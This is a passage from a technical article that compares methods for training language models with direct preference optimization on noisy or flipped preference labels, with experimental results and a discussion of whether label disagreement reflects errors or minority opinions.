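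The choice is sensible for removing errors, but it does not aim at the true preference rate. These are the σ(u)^g weights on well-ranked pairs from earlier, with g = 1/β′, so they multiply every optimal margin by β′/(β′ − 1) when β′ is above 1 and leave no finite optimum at the default of 1. The table compares the methods on two pairs with 20% flips, assuming a policy that can fit every pair:

| Method | True rate 90%, observed 74% | True rate 60%, observed 56% |
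|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 56% |
| Label smoothing | 64% | 54% |
| Robust DPO or exact likelihood | 90% | 60% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 89% | 62% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

As the assumed flip rate approaches one half, the exact-likelihood weight becomes proportional to the default weight, σ(u). The default weight therefore suits labels that are barely more accurate than coin flips.

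Wu and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data and measured how often its answers beat the dataset's preferred ones. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 61.7% for Dr. DPO, 53.5% for robust DPO and 49.0% for DPO. Dr. DPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was 7.96, compared with 8.32 for DPO, so moving further from that policy doesn't explain its higher win rate. But Dr. DPO's win rate was lower without added flips, at 56.7%, and flipping 40% of the labels should not improve a model. Its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell as expected, from 66.2% to 58.8%, and stayed above DPO's at every noise level.

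*ROPO* also relies on the model's predictions to assess each label. According to Qu and colleagues, it alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss, which suppresses gradients from uncertain examples, and filtering out suspected errors. Luo and colleagues describe its weights as non-negative and subject to a budget for how much data to keep, so the method can discard a label but not reverse it. When a pair has conflicting labels, discarding only those that disagree with the model's predictions can make the pair look unanimous, as happened with hard selection in self-paced learning.

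### Learning the weights

A developer can train a second model to set the weights instead of choosing a formula. Meta-Weight-Net, from 2019, learned to turn an example's loss into a weight by checking how the resulting model performed on a small set of clean labels. Qu and colleagues describe two recent versions for preference data, MetaPO and *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, the earlier method mentioned in the first section. MetaPO uses how a pair's margin changes during training, how much it fluctuates and how far the policy has moved from the reference. Such methods usually need a set of reliable labels for checking the weights.

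PACMR-DPO, which Qu and colleagues published in July 2026, does without one. Its weight is σ(a · u + b), where a small neural network computes a and b from the sum and difference of the two implicit rewards. At the inner level of training, the policy learns from the weighted DPO loss. At the outer level, the program tries out a policy update, measures a separate loss on the result and adjusts the network to lower that loss.

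Computing exact gradients for the outer level would take too much memory, so the program moves the policy's trainable parameters slightly forwards and backwards along the gradient of the outer loss. If a training pair's loss rises and falls with the outer loss, training on that pair should lower the outer loss, so the network learns to give it more weight.

Qu and colleagues prove that this two-level procedure can recover the margins that clean labels would teach. The proof assumes that:

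- the outer loss uses the true preference rates,
- data are unlimited,
- a pair's true label doesn't affect its chance of entering either dataset, and
- the policy and the weights can be set separately for each pair.

The result follows almost directly from these conditions. The weights can move each margin anywhere, and the outer loss is lowest at the true margin, so the best weights set each margin to its true value. The researchers call this result idealized because nobody knows the true rates in practice.

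The practical method replaces the clean labels with a consistency test. It translates a prompt from English into Chinese and back, leaving the two responses unchanged. If the policy assigned at least 60% probability to one response being better for the original prompt, the outer loss rewards it for preferring the same response for the back-translated prompt. The theorem doesn't cover this loss, because a policy can consistently prefer the wrong response.

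The researchers' own validation shows how often this happens. On the dialogue data, the confident judgments of a DPO model trained on the original labels disagreed with those labels 24.4% of the time. Translation reversed only 2.8% of the judgments. The model therefore contradicted the label and kept its judgment after translation on at least 21.6% of the pairs. On Reddit summaries, the figure was at least 11.4%.

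The experiments used Llama-2-7B. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same flipped labels. The table shows each model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points. Robust DPO and label smoothing were given the true flip rate.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flips | Summaries, 30% | Summaries, 40% | Dialogue, 20% flips | Dialogue, 30% | Dialogue, 40% |
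|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | −21.9 | −24.4 | −14.8 | −20.8 | −20.9 | −9.3 |
| Robust DPO | 32.9 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 32.5 | 22.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 44.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 44.0 | 23.6 |
| Fixed weight σ(u) | 44.3 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 20.0 |
| Weights learned from clean labels | 41.4 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 41.0 | 59.0 | 22.9 |
| PACMR-DPO | 47.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 44.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 |

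Dr. DPO at its default setting and the fixed weight σ(u) use the same relative weights within each batch, yet their scores differ by up to 5.4 points. Smaller differences between other methods may therefore be due to chance. PACMR-DPO's clearest gains over the fixed weight are on summaries with 40% flipped labels and dialogue with 30%. In both cases, weights learned from a few hundred clean labels did about as well.

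The network did learn to recognize many flipped pairs. On summaries with 20% flips, its average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40% flips, the weights hardly distinguished the two groups, averaging 0.52 and 0.50. The method still beat DPO by 24 points there, so most of that gain must come from something other than down-weighting flipped pairs.

One possible explanation for the gain is the size of the margins. In every column, the methods that enlarge margins beat DPO, and label smoothing, which shrinks them, does worse than DPO. DPO with a lower β would also move the policy further for the same margin. Wu and colleagues found that lowering β did not bring DPO with 40% of labels flipped up to the level of DPO with clean labels. But Qu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for all methods, so their results don't show how much of the gain a lower β would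 have achieved.

### Estimating the reliability of each verdict

As mentioned earlier, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, puts a reliability score w inside the probability of each verdict:

w · σ(u) + (1 − w) · σ(−u).

This is the exact likelihood again, but with a separate flip rate, 1 − w, for each verdict. Without further restrictions, training could account for any verdict that contradicts the model's prediction by raising that verdict's flip rate. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on −log w. The penalty is zero when w is 1 and stops growing once w is small.

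Training begins with a short period of ordinary DPO. The program then measures how strongly the policy contradicts each label, in units of the typical spread of the margins. A label keeps a reliability of exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts it by more than a cutoff, which was 0.85 units in the language-model experiments. With these settings, a label that the policy contradicts by 2 units ends with a reliability of about 0.64, and no label falls below 0.54. At 0.5 the program would ignore the label, and below 0.5 it would reverse it, which the method allows at other settings.

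Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. If a verdict is as likely to be flipped as not, and we know the true reward difference d between the two responses, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is still wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 10% when one response is preferred 90% of the time. Identifying every flip in a dataset of n comparisons requires reward differences of the order of log n. For the roughly 20,000 comparisons in their experiment, log n is 9.9, which corresponds to a preference of 99.995%.

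For a simple linear model, the method provably finds the right direction for the reward and identifies the flipped labels above a certain margin, even if a fixed share of the labels is wrong. The proof requires the signal to grow with the dataset and the first fit to point in roughly the right direction. The guarantee doesn't cover the settings used for the language model.

The simulations match the analysis of random flips. The methods barely differed in the direction of the learned reward, with errors of 0.383 radians for DPO and 0.378 for the new method. They differed much more in total error, which includes the reward's scale: 0.632 for DPO, 0.406 for robust DPO, 0.385 for the exact likelihood and 0.381 for the new method. When only clear-cut verdicts could flip, the new method found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the verdicts it flagged were real flips.

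The language-model results are more mixed. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback, with three seeds per setting. A reward model compared its answers with those of a model trained with DPO on unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two are equally good. PLC-DPO, another recent method, mixes each label with its reverse by an amount that depends on the policy's margin.

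| Method | Win rate, 10% flips | Win rate, 20% flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Accuracy on unflipped test pairs after 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

Reliability-Weighted DPO and PLC-DPO hold up well by win rate and write the best answers according to the reward model, but they are the worst at predicting held-out preferences. Ranking the methods by that accuracy, shown in the last column, nearly reverses their order by win rate. The amount of training may explain part of the win rates. With no flipped labels, DPO's win rate rose from 37.8% after one epoch to 50.0% after two, so a method that enlarges margins faster could raise its win rate partly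 by having the same effect as longer training.

### Mistakes or minority views?

An observed split of 74 to 26 could come from a true preference rate of 90% with 20% of the labels flipped, or from accurate labels in a population where 26% of people prefer the second response. The labels are the same in both cases, so a method that corrects the flipped labels will distort the accurate ones. If the labels are accurate, robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% still raises the preference to 90%. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the policy's odds in favor of the majority's choice by an additional factor of about 100,000. Dr. DPO at its default setting raises the preference even more, pushing it towards 100%.

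Researchers often count disagreement as noise. The noise estimate of 20% to 40% in *ROPO* includes ambiguous preferences. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists human subjectivity, inconsistency and changes of mind as sources of noise, and argues that collecting more data is unlikely to remove it. Wu and colleagues found that Dr. DPO beat DPO even without added label flips, and took this as a sign that the dialogue data already contained wrong labels. But the result would look the same if Dr. DPO had only strengthened majority preferences.

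Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that the risk is real. With 10% of the labels flipped, their method flagged 12.8% of all labels as less reliable, and only about a quarter of those were flips. Across the three noise levels, it flagged 11% to 13% of the unflipped labels and about 30% of the flipped ones. Some of the unflipped labels it flagged may have been errors in the original dataset, but others were probably correct labels that were unlikely under the policy. Each flag does limited damage because the method reduces a label's influence without reversing it.

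Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a minority of the labels is wrong, but always for the same kind of comparison. DPO then learns the wrong rule for those comparisons, and a method that starts from this fit stays near it, treating the wrong labels as correct because they match the model. In their simulations with 40% of the labels flipped based on an irrelevant feature, no method recovered the right direction.

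The experiments show that these methods can reduce the harm from randomly flipped labels. But the researchers created the errors by reversing labels at random or according to features of the comparison, so the results don't show what happens to the preferences of a real minority.

Asking the same annotators to judge some pairs twice would help separate errors from opinions. If each verdict flips independently 20% of the time, two judgments by a person with a fixed opinion match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If annotators instead disagree because they hold firm but different opinions, each person's two judgments should nearly always match. The rate at which repeated judgments match therefore gives an estimate of ε without anyone having to decide which response is better, although it counts a change of mind as an error.

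A developer could then compare the average weight a method gives to each annotator group's judgments. If one group repeats its judgments as reliably as the others but gets lower weights, the method is discounting that group's opinions.
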